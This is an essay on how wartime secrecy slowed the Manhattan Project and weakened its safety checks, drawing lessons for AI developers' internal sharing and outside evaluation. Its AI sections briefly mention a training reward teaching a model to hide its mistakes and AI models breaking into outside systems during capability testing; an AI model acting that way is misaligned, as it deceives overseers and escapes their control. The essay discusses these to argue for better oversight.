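In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) argued that dividing up knowledge had slowed the work. He and Enrico Fermi had been measuring fission at Columbia University, where the chemist Harold Urey was working on separating isotopes. From the autumn of 1940, officials barred the uranium groups from exchanging views freely. Szilard's side had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but it was a handful of British physicists, able to discuss both fission and isotope separation with each other, who saw that separated uranium-235 would make a light bomb.

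The same notes describe other delays:

| What happened | Time lost, by Szilard's account | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Columbia groups missed the idea of a small bomb | Autumn 1940 to mid-1941 | Officials had stopped them from exchanging views |
| The War Department chose Stone and Webster to help build the first plutonium plants | Four months | Nearly all the scientists thought the firm unsuitable, but officials took four months to agree |
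| Officials moved the trial reactor from Chicago to Tennessee | Five months | They wrongly expected to build the production reactors there too |
| The Chicago laboratory designed a heavy-water reactor and then had to stop | April to August 1943 | Officials would not let it work with any firm but DuPont, and the laboratory organised the design badly |

Only the Columbia case is mainly about compartmentalisation. The Chicago scientists already knew enough to object to Stone and Webster and to the Tennessee site, but nobody with authority listened to them. Telling them every secret the Army had would not have changed that. Secrecy may have played some part in the heavy-water case, because people had defended DuPont's monopoly on producing heavy water as a way to keep other firms from learning about it.

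Szilard gave a better example of how narrow questions could distort advice. If somebody asked the Chicago scientists for a safe distance between reactors, he wrote, they would make the most pessimistic assumptions and answer ten miles. If they had dealt with the problem as a whole, they would have balanced safety against time and the cost of roads and railways. By his account, the Army was building 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railway at Hanford.

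He told the senators that security rules had also stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with Canadian colleagues, who then developed a more efficient process. He meant this as a complaint, but the Canadians might not have looked for a better process if the Americans had shared theirs.

### Fast neutrons and the British report

A bomb needs fast neutrons, and Ord says the American programme failed to consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British explained it. Compartmentalisation cannot explain most of that delay, because physicists in America knew about fission from January 1939 and could discuss it with each other until the autumn of 1940. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out the idea in Britain in March 1940, before the American restrictions began. Like the Americans, the Germans seem to have missed it, but Soviet physicists found it.

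The restrictions could therefore have prolonged the American mistake by about nine months, from the autumn of 1940 to the middle of 1941. Even this estimate assumes Fermi, Szilard and Urey would have had the idea soon after they started talking again. They might have, since they worked at the same university and had the measurements. But Szilard also blamed the slow progress in those years on a shortage of money and on officials who would not let the scientists make arrangements with industry.

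The British then sent over the MAUD Committee's findings and waited for a response. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out what had happened. He discovered that Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Oliphant told Ernest Lawrence about the results, and the two pressed for action in Washington.

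Bush went to Roosevelt about three months after he and Conant received a draft, so the delay in acting on the report was no longer than that. A strict need-to-know rule would have required Briggs to pass the report on, because the physicists could not do their job properly without it. His failure to do so looks more like bad management than compartmentalisation. Still, secrecy made the mistake harder to correct, because scientists could not ask for a report they did not know existed.

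### Thermal diffusion and the linked plants

The project's managers were also slow to see that their enrichment plants would work better together. Each process was most efficient over a different range of enrichment. To use invented numbers, suppose the electromagnetic plant can handle a fixed weight of uranium each day. If another plant first raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent, the same weight of uranium contains twice as much uranium-235, and the electromagnetic plant's output roughly doubles.

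Thermal diffusion was useful for the first step of enriching uranium but could not reach bomb grade. According to Ord, this is why the project did not try it until late. The managers had been comparing the methods as rivals that each had to do the whole job. The thermal diffusion plant took only about 1 per cent of the project's budget, so cost was not much of an obstacle. Groves later regretted that the project had not considered it earlier as one stage in a longer process.

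Secrecy made it harder for the Navy's engineers to learn that Oak Ridge could use slightly enriched uranium, though rivalry between the Army and the Navy could have kept them from learning it anyway. Neither secrecy nor rivalry explains why Groves and his advisers did not think of linking the Navy's process to the Oak Ridge plants until 1944. They knew about the plants, and they knew about the process because they had rejected it.

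Szilard's argument for openness still has some force here. He thought the project should give the basic facts to many scientists, because nobody could predict which of them would invent a better way to separate uranium. A few busy managers might miss something that an engineer with more time would notice. However, Szilard knew a good deal about the gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants, and in February 1944 he too described them as two separate methods, both "clumsy".

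Deciding earlier to link the plants might have saved weeks or months on the uranium bomb. Any exact figure would be a guess, because the gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants had serious problems of their own.

### Feynman's computing group

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, told a story about people working more slowly because they didn't know what their work was for. A group of technically trained soldiers ran calculations for the implosion bomb on IBM punched-card machines, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. In a lecture thirty years later, Feynman recalled that Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for him to explain the work. The soldiers became excited, started working at night without supervision and invented better methods. Feynman said they had taken nine months to do three problems before the explanation, and did nine problems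 in three months after it.

That is nine times as fast, but the explanation was not the only change. Feynman had recently taken over from a manager who had become too fascinated by the machines to run the group properly. The group also learned to run more than one problem through the machines at once, and practice would have helped too. Feynman was telling a good story from memory, and we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

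The soldiers' case is nevertheless the clearest example of secrecy slowing people down. They worked inside the secure site, had no other way to find out what they were calculating, and needed only one lecture. Knowing what a higher pressure meant in their own calculation was enough to help them improve it, so they didn't need to learn how the whole bomb worked.

### Groves's reply

Groves wanted scientists to keep to their own tasks because he thought wider discussion would distract them. To test this, we would want records of how scientists spent their time before and after they learned about other groups' work, or a comparison of similar groups under different rules. Los Alamos held an open colloquium and still finished the bomb, but it also had a fixed deadline and a director who could move people between problems, which may have helped keep the work focused.

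Some of the evidence supporting Groves comes from Szilard. Designing a heavy-water reactor at Chicago in 1943 occupied many scientists and engineers for four months. Managers there asked for another 130 highly trained people, and Fermi and his colleague Eugene Wigner concluded that the laboratory's work was too badly organised to succeed. Szilard also wanted to develop a reactor cooled by liquid bismuth. The water-cooled reactors at Hanford worked without either alternative, so more effort on these two designs would not have brought the bomb any closer.

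But water cooling had itself been a side project. In 1942 the laboratory officially favoured helium, and Wigner had one engineer to help him with the water-cooled design. Szilard wrote that the scientists received an order that September that would have stopped the work if they had obeyed it. DuPont adopted Wigner's design in February 1943.

Szilard accepted that most of the laboratory's work had to be done under orders, but he wanted 10 to 20 per cent of the scientific staff to be free to pursue whatever they thought essential. That seems a reasonable answer to Groves, because it limits how much effort scientists can waste on their own curiosity while still allowing for the chance that somebody like Wigner is right.

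### What happened to secret patents

These cases all depend on people's recollections and on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) has much better data, though on a different kind of secrecy. During the war, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent, pay a $10,000 fine and spend two years in prison. Almost all the orders ended on 30 November 1945.

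Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government records, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He could not simply compare them with other patents, because officials had picked out the more important inventions, which later inventors were more likely to build on anyway. Instead he used the fact that the orders ended at the same time. An invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years, and one from 1945 only for months. He measured later invention by whether subsequent patents cited the earlier one, and calculated

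effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − non-secret, filed in 1945) − (secret − non-secret, filed in 1940)

comparing patents in the same technical class and year. If officials chose important inventions in much the same way throughout the war, the subtraction removes the effect of their choice. Gross found little sign that their standards had changed.

Among firms that did not work for OSRD, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret for longer. The gap was mostly in citations from inventions made three or four years later and then faded, so the longer secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the original ideas. Firms that had received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least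 1960. The orders did keep information hidden, as new technical words from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only after the orders ended.

Citations are an imperfect measure. The Patent Office began printing them only in 1947. Its examiners chose most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but not that one inventor had read about the other's work.

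The study bears only indirectly on the speed of the bomb project. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945. He studied finished inventions and what other firms did years later, whereas compartmentalisation kept colleagues from seeing each other's unfinished work. He found no detectable effect on the inventions of OSRD contractors, who could ask permission to share them with others in the war effort. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), which summarises an earlier version of the study, describes the effect on contractors as weaker. Either result suggests that secrecy does less damage when people can get permission to share information with those who need it.

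Congress preserved the government's power to issue such secrecy orders after the war by passing the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites the Act as a precedent for controls on AI research. Supporters of such a treaty want to slow the research, so they might regard fewer follow-on inventions as a benefit.

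### How long was the delay?

Szilard's eighteen months is roughly the time from the autumn of 1940 to the spring of 1942, when the programme began planning factories. To reach that figure, we have to blame compartmentalisation for everything that went wrong in between. Secrecy could plausibly have caused a delay of at most about a year at this stage: the nine months before the British report arrived and the three months before Bush acted on it. Even that assumes that, without secrecy, the Columbia scientists would have had the crucial idea almost immediately.

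Having the idea earlier would also not have brought the bomb forward by the same amount of time. The United States was still at peace, and even after it entered the war, nine months passed before Groves took charge of the project. The later cases might add weeks or months to the delay, but only where the slower work was holding up everything else. A delay of a few months seems likely and about a year is possible, but the evidence for eighteen months is poor.

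### Which findings should cross the walls

An AI developer that restricts information inside the company faces a similar choice. It should be most willing to share a finding when another team needs it for its work and a rival could do little with it. If a training team discovers that a new reward has taught a model to hide its mistakes, the people who test the model need to know, because otherwise they may trust a good score without question. They don't need the full training method, which would be far more valuable to a competitor.

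Some safety findings are dangerous to share widely because they would help an attacker. A reliable way of getting round a model's safeguards, for example, should go to the people who can fix the problem and those deciding whether to release the model. A technical improvement that saves a lot of computing power can stay with a smaller group, although the company should expect other teams to waste some time rediscovering it.

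The wartime cases also suggest telling people what their work is for. A safety team that is asked only how often a model refuses a certain request can answer correctly without learning that the company plans to let the model run its servers. Like the Chicago scientists with their ten miles, the team would probably give different advice if it knew the whole problem.

Even when sharing is allowed, the person holding the information may forget to pass it on, as Briggs did. For serious safety findings, a developer could name the people who must receive each report, give them a deadline to respond, and have someone outside the team check that they did.

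## Did a secret programme judge its own dangers well?

Getting a safety finding to the right people does little good if the finding is wrong. Scientists usually catch one another's mistakes by publishing their work for strangers to criticise. The Manhattan Project's scientists could not publish, so they had to judge several new dangers themselves, including one that would have killed everybody on Earth if it had been real.

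### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller was interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He hoped a fission bomb could heat a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. Then he asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. If the fusing nitrogen heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world.

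Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was on holiday beside a lake. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, writes that Oppenheimer left Los Alamos for this trip in July 1943. The physicists Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that he left Berkeley in the summer of 1942, which fits the date of Teller's question much better.

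Bethe, an expert on fusion, had meanwhile checked the idea and found it "incredibly unlikely". He told the story in a 1991 interview with Horgan, who reproduced it in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe said he soon convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he got back. But Compton, the senior official whom Oppenheimer had gone to warn, never saw the calculations.

A log goes on burning only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, and the same is true of air. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a little less than a tenth of the energy from splitting a uranium nucleus. The collision has to be very violent because both nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other. The fast particles that come out then share their energy with the electrons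 around them. Hot electrons give off X-rays, and air is transparent to X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen. The physicists compared the two rates:

safety factor = rate at which the hot air radiates energy / rate at which fusion produces it

If the safety factor is above 1, the fire goes out.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin calculated in a secret report whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even then, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature.

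The safety factor fell towards 1 as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees. A fission bomb heats the air around it to only a few million degrees. The physicists also thought that a burning region would need a radius of at least 57 metres, because too much energy would escape from a smaller one. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium would have to fission completely, whereas only about one kilogram did in the Nagasaki bomb. A bigger fireball would not remove the safety margin, because hot electrons would pass even more of their energy to the radiation, according to the physicists' summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

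### What the scientists knew before the test

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their report in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Before the test, the project had Bethe's calculation and apparently a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, still unpublished, but no measurements of the nitrogen reaction. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was trying to show that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so he had a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty.

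Many accounts give a probability for the disaster. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth as large.) Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Ball, in Nautilus, questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

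Buck's number also does not match the kind of calculation the physicists did, which compared two rates of energy flow. A ratio of 1.6 or 1,000 does not translate into odds. Nobody seems to have estimated the chance that mattered, which was that the physicists had made a mistake, such as leaving out a reaction.

Nobody outside the project reviewed the work before Trinity. Ord blames wartime secrecy, and says that scientists who wanted their country to have the bomb may have been too ready to believe it was safe. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a few of its scientists, had the right to decide for everybody else that the checking was good enough. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no record that the scientists had even told the civilian government of the danger. In Germany, by contrast, the armaments minister Albert Speer recalled that he asked the physicist Werner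 Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and got no firm answer. Hitler knew of the possibility and joked about it.

By the morning of the test, most of the scientists treated the danger of the bomb setting fire to the air as a joke. Bethe remembered Fermi offering bets on it to relieve the tension. A letter to Time soon after the war called the story of Fermi's bet "completely false", but its writers were denying that he had seriously expected a disaster. Bethe worried only that the bomb would fizzle.

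### The checks that came later

Once the bomb was public, scientists outside the project could ask about its dangers. Early in 1946, before the Navy's planned tests at Bikini Atoll, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that an outsider would find the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. Officials forwarded his letter to Leslie Groves.

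In March of that year, Bethe (1946) published an explanation that any physicist could check. The centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times as hot as the air around an atomic bomb, and stars contain the same elements as air and water. If those elements burned easily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. He admitted that this argument relied on theories about the temperature inside stars, so he treated it only as support for the quantum-mechanical calculations.

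The missing measurement came in the early 1950s, when the United States was developing hydrogen bombs. At Oak Ridge, Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds built a machine to fire nitrogen nuclei at other nitrogen nuclei, and found that they fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Zucker recalled that for security reasons nobody had directly told the experimenters why the measurement was wanted. According to a profile of him from the Y-12 plant, he was asked to address the danger to the atmosphere, but his own recollection is the better evidence. By September 1953, Reynolds, Scott and Zucker were publishing openly on the subject in *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*.

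The government declassified the 1946 report in February 1973. (Wiescher and Langanke give 1979, but an official letter of 1975 already lists the report as declassified.) In November 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the alarm in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the government asked its Livermore weapons laboratory to check again. The laboratory's director described the result in the same 1975 letter (Batzel 1975, in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*). His staff had simulated an explosion of 375 megatons, far larger than any real bomb, and assumed that nitrogen reacted much more readily than it does. The burning stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. A simulated sea with more than a hundred times as much deuterium as the real one did not ignite either.

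So the physicists were right, and Bethe's quick check had already identified the main reason. They also deserve credit for taking the question seriously and for assuming the worst where they lacked data. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report by calling for more work, because their argument was complicated and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

Secrecy explains the lack of outside review, but haste better explains the lack of a measurement. Zucker's final machine took about nine months to design and install, and nobody was going to delay the bomb for that. Ord suggests an easier precaution, asking one group of cleared scientists to make the strongest case against going ahead and a second group to work through the problem independently. Compton had plenty of suitable people at Chicago in 1944, when their main work was largely done, and using them would have revealed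 nothing to an enemy.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb yielded fifteen megatons. Its designers at Los Alamos had expected about five, though early press reports collected in Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* gave a range of four to six.

The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to take part in the reaction and assumed that lithium-7 would do almost nothing. But very fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 nuclei and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is an excellent fuel. By Ord's account, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands in the Marshalls and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

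Ord uses this mistake to question the earlier calculation. The Los Alamos scientists had spent longer on Bravo and knew much more about fusion by 1954, yet they were badly wrong. He argues that if the world is at stake, the chance of a major error should be below 1 per cent, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe the earlier calculation met that standard.

Able experts can all overlook the same reaction, as the designers of the Castle Bravo test did. But they needed an accurate yield for a fusion device, so any reaction they left out would change the answer. Bethe and his colleagues only had to show that air could not sustain a fusion reaction, and they chose assumptions that made one look likely. A threefold error would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but only at temperatures tens of thousands of times higher than a fission bomb could produce in air. At the temperatures a bomb could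 reach, the margin was vastly larger, and the stars provided a separate check. Bravo is a good reason to demand a second opinion on this kind of calculation, but it is weak evidence about how likely the 1942 calculation was to be wrong.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The project did less well with more ordinary dangers, and at Oak Ridge the cause was plainly secrecy. Richard Feynman, in the lecture that also describes his computing group, said that the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers wheeling around a large bottle of uranium solution. Segrè asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was enriched, and they saw no reason not to.

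Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much in one place, so they assumed the plant was safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium-235. Less than a kilogram of uranium-235, dissolved in the right amount of water, can start a chain reaction. The reaction could give everyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation, though it would not explode like a bomb.

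Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger. If the officers objected to sharing the secret, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how the material behaved. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. The plant's engineers then redesigned their storage and piping themselves. According to *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, the official catalogue Los Alamos published in 2000, Oak Ridge had no criticality accident until June 1958, when enriched uranium solution drained into a drum and eight workers received significant doses but survived.

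### Deaths in Philadelphia and Los Alamos

On 2 September 1944 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive compound used in enrichment, exploded at the Navy's thermal diffusion pilot plant in Philadelphia. The explosion broke nearby steam pipes, and the steam reacted with the compound to form hydrofluoric acid. Peter Bragg, a Navy engineer, and Douglas Meigs, who worked for the contractor, died of their burns. Soldiers training to run the new plant at Oak Ridge were among the injured.

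Investigators blamed the cylinder, which was steel with a nickel lining. Cylinders made entirely of nickel would have been safer, but the Army had taken the available nickel for its own plants. The main causes were therefore haste and competition for materials, and the bomb project's high priority made the Navy's work more dangerous. After the accident, the project kept secret what had exploded. The letter to *Time* that defended Fermi also claimed that "only one fatal casualty" had occurred apart from ordinary industrial accidents. Readers could not know that two men had died in an explosion of uranium hexafluoride, so they could not judge whether it was an ordinary industrial accident.

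The one casualty was presumably Harry Daghlian, a young physicist at Los Alamos. On the evening of 21 August 1945 he was working alone, stacking heavy bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close it came to criticality. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the metal. His instruments showed that one more brick would be too many, but he dropped it on the pile as he pulled it away, and he died in September.

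Nine months after that accident, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium. Seven other people were in the room. Slotin was holding two beryllium shells apart with a screwdriver when it slipped and the shells closed. He knocked them apart, but he died nine days later.

The laboratory had let skilled people rely on steady hands, and it continued to do so after the first death. Both men understood the danger as well as anybody alive, so ignorance does not explain their deaths. Secrecy does not explain them either, and there was no longer a war to win, because Japan had already announced its surrender when Daghlian went back to work that evening. After the second death, Los Alamos banned such experiments by hand and had its staff run them by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. An outside inspector might well have insisted on this after Daghlian's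 accident, or before it.

### Fallout from Trinity

In June 1945 the physicists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned that the Trinity test could spread dangerous radioactive dust well beyond the site. The project's doctors persuaded Groves to prepare for an evacuation, and soldiers stood by with trucks. But the project's leaders wanted a result while President Truman was meeting Stalin at Potsdam, so they fired the bomb on 16 July. The chief meteorologist had preferred a date later that week.

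Monitors found some of the highest radiation readings in a canyon about twenty miles away. The next day they discovered an occupied house there that was not on their maps. The Army did not evacuate the family or tell them about the fallout. Its press statement blamed the flash and noise on an accident at an ammunition store. Many local people drank rainwater collected from their roofs, and nobody advised them to stop.

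Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, told Groves five days after the Trinity test that any future site should have no inhabitants within 150 miles. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that its fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, though the figure is very uncertain because nobody measured what people ate and drank in 1945. Congress did not extend federal compensation to New Mexico's downwinders until 2025.

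Haste made the fallout harder to predict, and its danger was harder to judge because doctors then knew little about the effects of small doses. Secrecy did the most harm after the explosion, when the Army knew where the dust had fallen and could have told families to throw away their water without explaining why.

### The plutonium injections

Workers at Los Alamos risked breathing in or swallowing plutonium, and the doctors could estimate how much a worker had absorbed only by measuring the plutonium in his urine. To find out how the two amounts were related, doctors working with the project injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients between April 1945 and July 1947. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at Oak Ridge who was in hospital after a car accident.

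President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate these and other cases. In its final report, in October 1995, the committee found that the doctors had not expected the injections to benefit the patients and that, with one possible exception, the patients had not consented. It also found that officials had kept the experiments secret after the war largely to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. In a memorandum of April 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff not to release documents on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion".

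The doctors had a legitimate reason for wanting the information, which would protect thousands of workers. The word "plutonium" was secret in 1945, but a doctor could have asked a patient's permission to inject a radioactive substance without naming it. Wartime haste does not excuse the doctors either, because most of the injections took place after Japan surrendered. Secrecy kept anyone who might have objected from finding out, but it did not force the doctors to do wrong.

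### Who checks an AI developer?

People who worry about advanced AI cite the story of the burning atmosphere. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students want developers to calculate the chance of losing control of a very powerful system before releasing it, as Compton supposedly did before Trinity (PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*). Tegmark estimated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

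Compton's three-in-a-million figure is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because it probably never came from a calculation. The physicists could show that air would not burn because they knew the physical laws involved and could observe the stars. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how an AI system more capable than its makers would behave. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the current estimates as best guesses, with no scientific way to determine the odds. Tegmark's team modelled supervision as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, so their results depend on how well that contest represents real supervision.

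Developers could more usefully copy Konopinski and his colleagues, who assumed the worst and then asked whether the danger remained. A safety case does something similar. It is a written, evidence-backed argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers already write them for nuclear plants. An AI developer might argue that a model cannot help anybody build a biological weapon, even when skilled testers try to make it do so. The argument could fail because of something nobody thought to include, as with lithium-7, so people who did not write it should look for omissions. Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier models, but developers that write them do so voluntarily.

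System cards, in which a developer describes how it tested a new model and what dangers it found, are much more common. They began as voluntary documents, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must also state how far external evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any. A published card is a big improvement on a secret report because outsiders can criticise the reasoning. They usually can't repeat the tests, however, because the developer controls access to the model and may have removed its safeguards for testing.

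External evaluators can get round this problem if the company lets them in. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. Evaluators who work there every day should see failures and disagreements that never reach a system card. But these commitments are voluntary, and the company can usually limit what evaluators see or publish. Oppenheimer set a good example when he refused to take responsibility for a plant at Oak Ridge whose staff had not been told the facts. If an evaluator can afford to lose the client, it can likewise refuse to endorse a model unless it gets access to the evidence.

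Illinois has gone further and passed an audit law, so outside checks there have a legal basis and don't rely on a company's promise. How much an auditor can find will depend on whether they can examine the tests themselves or only confirm that the company followed its own written procedures. An auditor who could only check procedures would have found little wrong at Los Alamos in August 1945, when working by hand was the accepted procedure.

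Testing can itself be dangerous. Daghlian and Slotin received fatal doses of radiation during experiments meant to show how close plutonium was to a chain reaction, and in 2026 some AI models got into outside computer systems while developers were testing the models' ability to do harm. Los Alamos could protect its staff with a quarter of a mile of empty land, but an AI developer has to rely on software barriers, and the models it most needs to test are the most likely to get past them.

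## Could the programme stop once Germany was no threat?

Many of the project's scientists accepted its haste and the resulting dangers because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building one, but the project went on. In *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, Makhijani (2025) writes that the Americans sped up the work that December so that they could use atomic bombs before the war ended. Eight months later they dropped two on Japan, although the scientists had never feared that Japan would build one.

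### What Germany did

The German programme started well. By April 1942, according to Ord, its physicists had built a test reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did the same. A self-sustaining chain reaction was within reach, and the physicists could have used this result to ask for a much larger programme. Werner Heisenberg realised only after the war how important that moment had been.

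By then the German army had decided to keep the work small. *The Nazi Nuclear Program* (2009), a post on the personal blog The Velvet Rocket, describes how, after the Soviet counter-attack and Pearl Harbor, when Germany faced a long war, Army Ordnance first asked its scientists when they could deliver a weapon. The scientists answered that they could build a bomb in principle, but that it would need great resources and could not be done soon. The army continued the research in laboratories and did not build factories. A personal blog is a weak source for the details, but Alex Wellerstein gives a similar outline on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. He adds that the Germans thought nobody else was likely to succeed either.

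They reached this conclusion in 1942, just as the Americans were deciding to build factories. An accident then set back the German prototype reactor, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied its heavy water. Most German experiments arranged the uranium in layers, which worked poorly. The physicists first tried a lattice of separate pieces in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived, and came close to a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago had achieved a chain reaction in December 1942.

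Even with hindsight, Ord considers a German bomb a serious threat, because Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. That shows Germany could afford one programme of this size, but not that it could afford two. The Nazis had also driven out many of the people they needed. About half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 emigrated, and some helped the British and Americans.

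### What the Allies knew

In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work, as Wellerstein points out, and asked for some in the same memorandum. He assumed that German physicists were as capable and well informed as his own. His fear seems genuine, but it also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

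The Allies were slow to check whether the German programme was a threat. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States spied on it so little, since fear of it was a main reason for starting their own. Leslie Groves did not set up an intelligence group for this until late 1943. The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, because they could account for Heisenberg's movements too easily and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require.

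In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to accept this "as a final conclusion". He had heard repeatedly that Germany had enough raw material, and he knew that its scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. He wanted somebody to explain away both points first. This standard was very hard to meet, because however many places the spies searched, they could not rule out a factory somewhere else.

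Other officials became less worried during 1944. In February Henry Stimson told congressional leaders that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of them that it had been in a race early in the project. Bush added that the Allies had been bombing German industry heavily and that America was now probably well ahead.

Groves's Alsos mission removed most of the remaining doubt about a German bomb. Its scientists and intelligence officers followed the Allied armies through Europe, seizing papers and equipment, questioning physicists and testing river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

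Goudsmit wanted further confirmation, and Wellerstein thinks Groves was not entirely convinced until the Allies had captured the German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945. Preston (2017) likewise argues that the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered. When the Allies knew that Germany was no threat depends on how much certainty knowing requires, but even the latest of these dates was two months before the Trinity test.

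### Rotblat and the people who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He soon saw how much effort the bomb demanded even from the United States, and began to doubt that Germany could build one. In a 1998 interview for the National Security Archive, he said that he kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day fighting Germany. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave.

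Security officers then produced a thick file of reports that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that they were false. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos still insisted that he tell nobody his real reason for leaving, so he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat may not have left entirely by choice. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the British pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with Britain over French scientists on the project who wanted to visit Paris. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could simplify matters by removing anyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Both accounts could be true, since Rotblat may have asked to leave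 for his own reasons and Chadwick may have been glad to agree.

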